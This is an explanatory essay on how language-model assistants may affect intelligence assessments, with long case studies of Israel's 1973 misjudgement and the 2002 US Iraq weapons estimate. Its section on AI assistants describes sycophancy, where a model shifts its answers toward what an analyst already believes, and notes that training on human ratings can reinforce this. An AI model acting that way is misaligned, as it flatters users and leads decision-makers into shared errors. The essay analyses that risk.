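# AI assistants in intelligence analysis and the errors that analysts share

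## What intelligence assessments are and how language models are now used in them

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement about something that a government needs to know but cannot observe directly, such as what a foreign leader intends, whether a weapons programme exists or how likely a war is. Analysts base these judgements on incomplete and sometimes deceptive reports. Some analysts now use an analytic assistant, a system based on a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT), to help them search and summarise reports, weigh evidence or draft assessments.

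A country's intelligence services have sometimes made the same error, as Israel's did before the October 1973 war and America's did over Iraq's weapons in 2002. An AI assistant could make such errors more common if it agrees with whatever an office already believes, or rarer if it argues for neglected explanations. The effect depends on how the models behave and on how assessments are produced, because parts of that process already lead analysts to agree.

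### From raw reports to a judgement

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers delegate the gathering and interpretation of information to a service that can go where they cannot. Case officers recruit people with access to foreign deliberations, satellites photograph missile sites, and other collectors intercept communications. The analyst receives a stream of fragments that vary in value, some of which an adversary may have planted.

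Analysts rarely read new evidence without expectations. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as an analyst, manager and teacher, discussed this in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). Experts carry a "mind-set", a mental model of how things usually work in a given country or on a given issue. Davis did not think they could do without it. Events usually continue in the same direction, so analysts who rely on the model usually reach satisfactory answers and finish their papers on time. When a whole office shares a model, the office has a prevailing hypothesis, which is the explanation or forecast it already accepts when new evidence arrives.

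A draft then goes through review by managers and coordination with other offices and agencies. These stages are clearest in the National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal American product, which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* described in 2011. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, senior officials, military commanders, chairs of congressional committees and the National Intelligence Council (NIC), the body of senior analysts that manages the work, can request one. The NIC circulates terms of reference, which define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies coordinate it by negotiating over the text, sometimes at length. The agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence then consider the result before it goes to the president,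 senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. An agency that disagrees may record its view in the text or a footnote, but the conclusions stand as the Director's official position.

### Where the agreement comes from

Some of the agreement among agencies in an intelligence estimate predates the estimate, although to an outside reader it looks like many separate confirmations. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that the analysts who draft an estimate usually also wrote the earlier papers it draws on, and that the work consists mainly of compiling previous judgements and debating points of disagreement. The first draft therefore already contains the prevailing hypothesis before any other agency sees it.

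More agreement forms during review and coordination. Davis blamed intelligence failures on three habits, "boss think", "tribal think" and "no think". He doubted the popular explanation of groupthink, in which a small closed group talks itself into a mistake, because the failures he knew involved many argumentative people. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates in 1962, reckoned that at least a thousand professionals had contributed to the judgement that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. In "boss think", senior people act as if they own the accepted view of a subject. Davis admitted that he had held up a junior analyst's paper on a Latin American country because it contradicted his own opinion, shortly before events proved the analyst right. In "tribal think", colleagues who cover neighbouring parts of an issue each defend their own piece of the accepted view. In "no think",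 people who have spent days agreeing on a sentence are reluctant to reopen it for one ambiguous new report.

His best example dates from some months before the fall of the Berlin Wall. A CIA analyst circulated a draft arguing that the familiar obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep the issue off the agenda. Well-meaning colleagues each asked for small changes to soften an overstatement or correct a misreading. A senior reviewer then removed nearly all that remained of the argument from the key judgements, the summary that many readers take as the paper's message. Nobody suppressed the paper, and each edit may have been defensible on its own, but a reader of the final version would have had to search for its one new idea.

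Dissenting assessments are sometimes published. In 1983 an analyst concluded from strikes and riots that the Soviet Union faced serious instability. CIA experts fought the paper for nearly six months and refused to endorse even a diluted version, which the National Intelligence Council then published. Usually, though, the decision-maker receives a finished text that, as The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes, omits the alternatives the analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed.

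### Consensus errors and other failures

A consensus error is a wrong judgement shared by most of the analysts or agencies whose agreement readers take as confirmation. Suppose three analysts are each wrong one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than one time in a hundred. If they all rely on the same assumption, they can be wrong together as often as one time in five, and a reader then learns little more from all three than from one.

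One analyst's mistake is a lesser problem, because the process exists to catch it. Davis made such a mistake about Latin America, but a colleague held the better view and the agency published it in time.

Davis proposed a scorecard for assigning blame after an intelligence failure. He blamed analysts if they did not apply methods in regular use that would have produced a sound judgement. He blamed managers if a good method existed but competing priorities kept it out of regular use, and leaders if politics kept it out. If no available method would have given the right answer, he blamed history. Critics judging in hindsight are tempted never to blame history, and an office may blame it too readily when information was missing, since analysts who are sure of their answer have little reason to ask collectors for evidence against it.

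An assessment can be free of error even if an event it judged unlikely happens. Events that an analyst gives a one-in-ten chance should happen about one time in ten, so a single surprise is weak evidence that the probability was wrong. To judge the probability, a reviewer needs either a long run of forecasts or a record of the evidence and reasoning behind the one in question. In either case, the reviewer also needs to know what probability the analyst meant by a word such as "unlikely".

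### The American standards

The United States sets those numbers in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains common standards for analysis. The Belfer Center (2024) traces the rules to the intelligence reform law that followed the inquiry into the September 11, 2001 attacks. That law made the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responsible for the quality of analysis. ODNI established the standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

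The 2015 text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has four demands that bear on shared error. Objectivity requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, to consider contrary information and to watch for the pull of existing judgements. On sourcing, they must describe how good their sources are, including each source's access, motives and possible part in a deception. They should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, above all when uncertainty is great or when an improbable event would do great harm, and name the signs that would make an alternative more likely. And they must explain their uncertainty, using one of two sets of words for probability:

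| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

These bands are wide. If analysts call twenty separate events "very unlikely", one to four of them should happen. "Unlikely" includes events that happen almost half the time.

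Confidence is different from likelihood. It reflects the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic behind the judgement, and how well the analysts understand the subject. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but very little confidence in an estimate of even odds that a secretive ruler will sign a treaty. Because readers confuse confidence with likelihood, the directive forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

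The distinction has had political consequences. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) re-examined an assessment whose most disputed judgment was that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump win. The reviewers questioned whether "high confidence" was the right label for that judgment, which is different from calling it false, as DiResta (2025) recounts in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*. Standards had been in place for nine years when the assessment was written, but the reviewers also found a highly compressed timetable, excessive involvement by agency heads, and departures from normal drafting, coordination and review, TRT World reported.

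### Assistants in use in 2026

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covered the speech in detail, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written with no human involvement. Neither account gives the report's subject, its readers or the checks it passed, so it is unclear whether it was a demonstration or a product that somebody acted on.

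Ellis's plans are more informative. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and Semafor reports that it plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. These will draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to examine. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. Ellis also promised that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That promise is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgements, because whoever drafts them decides much of what the reader takes away. The German reunification paper, for example, lost its argument in the key judgements. Checking drafts against standards is also limited, because software can confirm that a paragraph on alternatives exists much more easily than it can confirm that anyone took the alternative seriously.

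The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise large volumes of open-source material and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. Little is public about how intelligence services outside the United States use AI, though Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was using it by 2024.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wants the agency to adopt new technology faster. In a June speech, published by the agency as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he said that the CIA would take "smart risks" because no approach to new technology is free of risk. Buying a new tool and assessing its security used to take three years or more in many cases, and the agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months. Ratcliffe added that "only people can decide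 which path to follow". But a security assessment checks whether a tool is safe to connect, and Ratcliffe mentioned no test of whether a tool distorts its user's judgement. Ellis said that the agency would buy from several suppliers, after a dispute in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to ease limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The stated motive was operational freedom, and using several suppliers would not necessarily bring several opinions as well.

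The widest deployment is in the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War and which includes several intelligence agencies. Its platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, mainly to reduce tedious work. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million people on the platform by June. By the start of September, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform, and the department was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to Fortune (2026). These totals overstate how much people use the tools in their daily work, because the Department of War (2026) counted everyone who had ever used the platform. It reported tens of millions of prompts in the first six months, or somewhere between a dozen and sixty per person. None of the figures separates intelligence analysts from other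 users.

The rules have mostly stayed the same. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the intelligence community's directive on AI, refers to Directive 203 on the problem of analytic bias, and the 2015 text of Directive 203 mentions only analysts and their products. The analyst therefore still has the duty to consider alternatives, however much of the work the assistant has done.

### Four points of contact

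An assistant can influence a judgement when the analyst frames the question, selects the evidence, weighs it or drafts the text. In a hypothetical case, a foreign army has moved three brigades towards a border, and the responsible office believes this is an exercise.

An analyst first frames the request, and one who asks for a summary of the signs that the exercise is routine reveals the prevailing hypothesis to the model. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, so training can strengthen agreement even where the user is wrong. A neutral request for the possible explanations of the movement reveals less about what the analyst believes, but the resulting list can still narrow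 the inquiry if it omits the right explanation.

Selection is harder to check because, if the assistant picks forty reports out of four thousand, the analyst can question those forty but has no easy way to notice what the search passed over. The triage that Ellis described is an example of this kind of selection.

Evidence is most useful to analysts when it is diagnostic, meaning much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Tanks on the road are about equally likely in an exercise and an attack, but deliveries of fresh blood to field hospitals are much more likely in an attack. A summary that lists both as "consistent with an exercise" is accurate, but it omits that the blood deliveries favor an attack, which is the only information here that could have changed the analysts' judgment.

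Edits made in drafting can change an assessment's substance, even though drafting looks the most clerical of the four. Changing "likely" to "very likely" raises the upper limit of the forecast probability from 80 to 95 per cent, and shortening a sentence can remove the clause that recorded a dissent. The text then goes to reviewers and other agencies. If they check it with the same model that helped to write it, their concurrence is weaker support for the assessment than it appears.

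## Israel's misjudgement before the October 1973 war

At about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights. Israel had held both positions since the Six-Day War of 1967. Its army depended on reservists, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, ordered their full mobilisation only that morning. On the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014). Israel recovered and won militarily after 19 days, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

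In November the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) placed most of the blame for the surprise on Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, and Brigadier General Arye Shalev, who ran its research department.

### The Concept

Israelis call the prevailing hypothesis of 1973 "the Concept". As the commission stated it, the Concept had two parts:

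- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, above all at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

Israeli military intelligence expected Egypt to wait for advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc before attacking. Analysts thought that Syria would not act alone because of its "overall weakness, especially in the air", in the words of a document quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. Their judgement of Syria therefore depended on their judgement of Egypt, and an analyst who was sure that Egypt was not ready could discount almost anything that Syria did.

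The Concept began as a sound reading of good sources. Egypt was then planning a large campaign to retake much of the Sinai peninsula, and its leaders doubted they could win it while Israel had air superiority. Events also seemed to confirm the Concept. President Anwar Sadat declared 1971 the "year of decisions", and it passed without a war, as did his later threats.

During 1972 Sadat decided instead on a limited war, in which his army would take a small part of Sinai under the protection of improved air defences and so force the great powers to negotiate the return of the rest. That war did not require long-range bombers, so Egypt's lack of them was no longer evidence about his intentions. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later said that he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Zeira denied this. Either way, military intelligence still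 expected Egypt to wait for the aircraft before going to war.

### A false alarm, a guarantee and a single estimate

In the spring of 1973 Egypt again appeared to be preparing for war. Israel's chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, predicted an attack, military intelligence disagreed, and none came. The episode raised the intelligence officers' credibility, according to a historical essay in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). It should have done so only slightly, because wars are rare and an office that always predicted peace would be right until one began. The same essay treats the spring scare as part of Sadat's deception, since repeated alarms led Israel to see the October build-up as another false alarm.

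Zeira had also guaranteed to the army that military intelligence would detect any intention to launch an all-out war early enough for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had based its defence plans on it. The army had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone if the estimate was wrong and an attack came as a surprise.

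Zeira's research department was the only body in the country that assessed intelligence, so there was no second estimate to compare with its own. The chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all received only its judgement. When they agreed that war was unlikely, they were mostly repeating what the department had told them. Partly for this reason, the commission cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility, holding that he had no duty to order precautions beyond those his advisers proposed. It recommended ending the monopoly, and military intelligence later added its own devil's advocate office.

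### The warnings and what became of them

Brookings' *Enigma* describes a secret visit by King Hussein of Jordan to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv on the evening of 25 September. Jordan was formally at war with Israel, but Hussein warned Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning an attack. A warning from a neighbouring head of state is hard to dismiss. Under the Concept, however, Syrian preparations meant little without Egypt, and Egypt still lacked the aircraft it was thought to need for war.

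Over the following days both armies moved to the front in a deployment that the commission called unprecedented in its size and its orientation towards the front lines. Military intelligence explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as a multi-arm exercise like those of earlier years. Both explanations were plausible, and Egypt had announced an exercise, but analysts matched the deployments to a familiar type of event and overlooked how they differed from earlier ones. For instance, Egyptian commanders had allowed soldiers to break the Ramadan fast, which makes more sense before combat than before an exercise.

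Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Southern Command, which faced Egypt, did look at the differences. In memoranda of 1 and 3 October, he argued that the exercise might be a cover for war preparations. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, left the argument out of the command's reports because it contradicted headquarters' estimate. As a result, nobody at headquarters read it, and Zeira learned of it only after the war. Gedalia was one of four intelligence officers the commission recommended dismissing, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports, from the commission's declassified records, that superiors reprimanded another intelligence officer who warned just before the war that Syria would attack.

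During the night of 4 October, Israel learned from intercepted communications that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. Of the week's intelligence, this best distinguished preparations for war from an exercise, since a government has little reason to evacuate families because its ally is holding an exercise. Zeira later testified that the evacuation had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. On the morning of 5 October the department's confidence began to weaken, yet its summary still gave war a "low probability", and at one point a probability "lower than low". Another report on the departures arrived at 4:45 that afternoon, and Zeira and the commission later disagreed about how it was handled.

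In its review of 5 October, the department listed many signs that Egypt and Syria had completed their preparations, but it still judged war unlikely. By then, five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs thought war was certain or highly likely. The political and military leaders who read the department's estimates did not know this.

The last warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian who spied for the Mossad. He met Zamir in London on the night of 5 October. At about 4:30 the next morning Zeira told the army that war would begin that day at six in the evening. The warning finally overturned the Concept, but it left less than ten hours for a call-up that needed at least two days, and the attack came four hours earlier than predicted. Because the army had been given the wrong hour, regular armoured units on the canal were still out of position when the Egyptians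 crossed.

### The listening devices

Elazar and Dayan had another reason for calm, which became public only decades later. Israel had secretly installed listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection", and its leaders believed these would almost certainly warn them of an attack. In *The "Special Means of Collection"*, Bar-Joseph (2013) uses declassified documents to argue that confusion over whether the devices were on is the missing explanation for why Israel did not mobilise despite having so much information.

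Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that from June 1973 operators used the devices only intermittently, with a maintenance test of a few hours every few weeks. Only Zeira could authorise their activation, and he feared that using them too early would expose them. According to Bar-Joseph's account, as told in the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*, Elazar was uneasy about the build-up and asked four or five days before the war whether the devices were on. Zeira let him believe that they were. The article adds that the army would mobilise its reserves, two thirds of its battlefield strength, only if the devices produced evidence of an imminent attack.

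A hypothetical calculation shows why the misunderstanding mattered. Suppose that the build-up alone had persuaded Elazar that the chance of war was 30 per cent, and that working devices would detect preparations for war nine times in ten. Silence from working devices would then reduce the chance to about 4 per cent, but if nobody had switched them on, their silence would be no evidence and the chance should stay at 30 per cent. Elazar could therefore reason correctly from what he had heard and still badly underestimate the chance of war.

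The commission criticised Zeira in 1974 for "exaggerated caution" in not using further measures that might have produced important information. This is probably a guarded reference to the devices. Zeira's motives are still in dispute. Bar-Joseph charges that Zeira deliberately misled Elazar and Dayan, but in a passage quoted by The Wilson Quarterly (2014) he also calls Zeira's conduct a mystery that historians are unlikely to solve fully. Raz re-examines the charge in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* and gives Dayan a larger part in the decision.

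### The same mistake in Washington

American intelligence agencies had their own satellites, intercepts and agents, but they made the same misjudgement. In December 1973 they completed a post-mortem, an official inquiry into the failure. It described the evidence of a coming attack as inconclusive but "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". It found no official warning from any office responsible for finished analysis, and judged the agencies' main conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

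Shryock (1977), who had run the programme that produced the inquiry, summarised the analysts' reasoning in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*. They reasoned that an Arab attack could end only in disastrous defeat and that any rational leader could foresee this. Since they considered Sadat and President Hafez al-Assad of Syria rational, they concluded that neither would attack. Unlike the Concept, this argument did not depend on Egyptian bombers, but both wrongly assumed that Egypt would fight only a war it could win on the battlefield. For Sadat, even a military defeat could be worthwhile if the war forced other powers to intervene.

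American analysts concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate of 17 May 1973 that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences. In a memorandum of 31 May (National Security Archive, 2013), the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) went further, calling war by autumn a "better than even bet" and explaining that Sadat would fight to draw in the great powers. Roger Merrick, the analyst behind the memorandum, reasoned mainly from Sadat's political position, in which diplomacy had failed and he had run out of alternatives. The department's own Near East office rejected the paper. When Henry Kissinger, the new secretary of state, asked for a fresh view on 30 September, INR itself called the chances of an attack "dubious". The post-mortem called the episode "a case of wisdom lost", and Shryock admitted that the post-mortem team never found a satisfactory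 explanation for it.

Better information did not correct the estimate either. On 29 September the CIA circulated a report of a Syrian plan to attack the Golan with at least four divisions on an 80-kilometre front, with brigade commanders already briefing their subordinates. On 6 October the agency still wrote in its daily bulletin that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Assad. The introduction to the CIA collection rejects the idea that analysts ignored such reports, since the files show them debating the evidence. The analysts gave that evidence too little weight against what they already believed.

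The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, may have come closest to predicting the war. Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, argues that by September its staff expected an Egyptian attack in early October, partly because the Egyptians had changed how they protected their military communications. But the agency was sending out about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, more than most analysts could read, and its rules discouraged it from issuing its own assessments. On 4 October it took the unusual step of sending someone, a young intern, to brief the CIA in person. The CIA's analysts were sceptical, and that afternoon the agencies again predicted no war in their joint warning report. Keeley relies heavily on the NSA's internal histories because nearly all the original reports are still secret, so this account may overstate how certain the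 agency was at the time.

The American and Israeli judgements were not independent. American analysts assumed that Israel would know if it were in danger, so Israeli calm reassured them. But the Israelis were wavering and had asked Washington for guidance and received none, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had also privately warned Kissinger that the Arabs were serious, but Kissinger did not share these warnings with the CIA.

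### Mindset, conduct or deception

The commission's main explanation was a shared mindset, which it called "obdurate adherence" to the Concept. American analysts, who were outside Zeira's control, made a similar mistake, which supports this explanation. Beliefs about Arab military ability were probably part of it. In July 1973 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency jointly stated that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal in force. But if five of the six senior Israeli analysts had come to expect war by 5 October, the mindset was weaker among the specialists than the commission's phrase suggests. The greater failure at that stage was that their opinion did not reach the people deciding on mobilisation.

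The conduct of individuals also explains much of the failure. The commission described Zeira as brilliant, extremely self-confident and inclined to act as the final arbiter of intelligence in Israel. He had held the post for only a year and inherited the Concept, but he reinforced it. Shalev testified that he had been willing to re-examine it from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it. Bar-Joseph's evidence strengthens the case against Zeira, since an honest answer about the devices might have led Elazar to press for mobilisation days earlier. It explains Washington's error only to the extent that Washington was relying on Zeira's estimate.

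Egyptian deception was also skilful. On 4 October at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers did not know that an attack was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Officers who believe they are on an exercise will talk as if they are, so intercepted conversations and well-placed informants could both mislead. Deception could not as easily hide the scale of the deployment or the departure of the Soviet families. It succeeded mainly by giving analysts an innocent explanation they were already inclined to accept.

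The three explanations are compatible, and a combination of them fits the evidence best. Egypt supplied an innocent explanation for its actions, the Concept made that explanation persuasive, and Zeira's control of both the estimate and the devices kept doubts from reaching his superiors. Major General Jackie Even, deputy commander of a division in Sinai, suggests in a memoir that the first days of the war might have gone no better with a timely warning. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) uses this view to argue that blaming intelligence has hidden other military failings.

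### Where the error could have been caught

- **From 1972, when Sadat changed his plan.** Analysts could have asked what kind of war Egypt could fight with the weapons it had. They knew about its improved air defences, and, if Zamir is right, about the new strategy too.
- **25 September.** Hussein's warning covered both countries, so it contradicted the assumption about Egypt on which the dismissal of Syrian preparations depended.
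- **1 to 3 October.** Gedalia had Siman-Tov's memoranda and could have forwarded them with his objections attached. The commission thought that the information Elazar already had at the start of that week justified a partial mobilisation.
- **1 or 2 October.** When Elazar asked about the listening devices, he could have asked for their latest product and its date.
- **4 October, in Washington.** The CIA's analysts had the NSA briefing and the detailed Syrian attack plan, and could have reported the disagreement to policymakers and to Israel.
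- **The morning of 5 October.** Zeira had the news of the Soviet families and the department's own list of war indicators, and a poll of his six senior analysts would have shown a majority expecting war. The commission held that Elazar should have recommended extensive mobilisation that morning at the latest, even with Egyptian and Syrian intentions still unclear.

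## The 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons

On 1 October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved a National Intelligence Estimate called *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. An American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for the weapons and found almost nothing of what the agencies had described. The comparison below comes from the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

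| Programme | Judgement in October 2002 | Finding of the Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | Iraq had not tried to restart the programme after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants to make the agents (high confidence) | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992, and had no mobile plants |
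| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. They were also partly right about intentions, since the Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume work on chemical weapons once sanctions ended.

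### Three weeks of drafting

An estimate usually takes three to six months, but this one took about three weeks. Senator Richard Durbin asked for it on 9 September 2002, and three other senators soon sent similar requests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the timetable. The drafters started from the wording of existing papers and circulated a text on 23 September. Analysts from all the agencies argued over it for one day, 25 September, and the agency heads approved it on 1 October.

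The National Intelligence Council skipped the usual review by outside experts. Its vice chairman told the committee that outsiders would only have formed an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. He was probably right, but then their agreement would have added little support to the estimate. A specialist committee on nuclear intelligence also tried several times to meet about the most disputed evidence but never did. The WMD Commission still concluded that the haste had little effect on the judgements, and the chronology supports this, because the CIA had already held its main positions for a year or more.

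### The underestimate of 1991

Those positions grew out of an earlier underestimate of Iraq's weapons. In November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no organised programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had a large one and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected, Iraq admitted making 30,165 litres.

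Analysts therefore had good reason to distrust an apparent absence of weapons, but for some years they were careful about what they claimed. In 1999, a year after United Nations inspectors left Iraq, they wrote that they had no specific evidence of a restarted nuclear programme, and in December 2000 they still saw no major steps towards one. The inspectors had been their best source, and after 1998 the CIA had no agent of its own inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. The agencies' judgements became firmer although their evidence was getting thinner. In the 1990s they had written that Iraq could have biological weapons, and by October 2002 they wrote that it "has" them. A consignment of aluminium tubes and an Iraqi defector's account explain most of the change.

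### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. They obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, agreed with the Department of Energy.

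Much of the dispute concerned facts that anyone could look up. The CIA and DIA thought the alloy pointed to a nuclear purpose, but Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used it in rockets. Iraq had too, and had told the IAEA so in 1996. The new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in Iraq's older rockets, including wall thickness. In the estimate, the majority treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser tolerances.

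Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that enriching uranium in rotors as narrow as the tubes was possible but inefficient. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq had built before 1991 with German help had four to five times the separating capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from the tubes to produce one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run centrifuges on that scale, and an order that large is easier to explain as ammunition.

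The Energy Department also thought the tubes' walls were too thick. The CIA replied that two old centrifuge designs, named Beams and Zippe after their inventors, had used thick-walled rotors, and that Iraq would build what it could because it had never managed a modern design without foreign experts. This was a reasonable argument, but the department answered that the Beams machine had never worked beyond a pilot plant and that the best version of the Zippe design needed thinner walls. The CIA then paid a contractor to spin the tubes. One reached 60,000 revolutions a minute before the estimate appeared. The contractor's later tests at higher speeds first seemed to show that the tubes were too weak and then, after a "correction", that they were strong enough. The CIA had not invited the department's experts to take part, and the department was unconvinced. A CIA analyst told the Senate Select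 Committee on Intelligence that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

The strongest evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges was the tight manufacturing tolerance Iraq demanded, which seemed excessive for a rocket. The Department of Energy argued that inexperienced engineers often over-specify parts when they copy a design, and the Nasser 81 was a copy of an Italian rocket, the Medusa. Iraqis gave the Survey Group a similar explanation after the war. They said their rockets had been inaccurate, and engineers under a demanding boss had tightened the specifications in the hope of improving them. The Survey Group did find some unresolved inconsistencies, including Iraq's use of lower-grade tubes for the same rockets just before the invasion, but it found no evidence of a centrifuge.

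The CIA could have tested the rocket explanation before the war. One of its officers suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges. It also relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, whose judgment that a rocket use was "highly unlikely" looked like independent confirmation. But the WMD Commission found that the centre's two main rocket analysts had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although Energy had published them in August 2001.

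When the agencies met on 25 September, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery sided with the CIA and DIA. Neither specialised in centrifuges, but a phrase such as "most agencies believe" gives every agency the same weight. The agencies were even less united on whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The CIA and DIA said they would not have concluded that it had without the tubes. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion because of other purchases and a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The documents behind that report were forged, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Energy's analyst later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. Only INR dissented from the overall judgement, writing that the evidence showed at most a limited effort.

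### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer with the code name Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. It passed his statements to the DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.

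Nobody took responsibility for checking whether the Iraqi informant Curveball was honest. The Defense HUMINT Service regarded itself as a "conduit" and thought that analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts could check only his story, which was detailed, technically possible and consistent with what they expected Iraq to do. In December 2000 they wrote that a "single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In September 2002 the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had mobile plants for making them.

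In the estimate, the drafters credited the claim to multiple sources. Three other people had indeed mentioned mobile facilities, but each had supplied a single report:

- An asylum seeker described transportable facilities in June 2001. He withdrew the story in October 2003.
- A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, spoke of mobile laboratories. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July.
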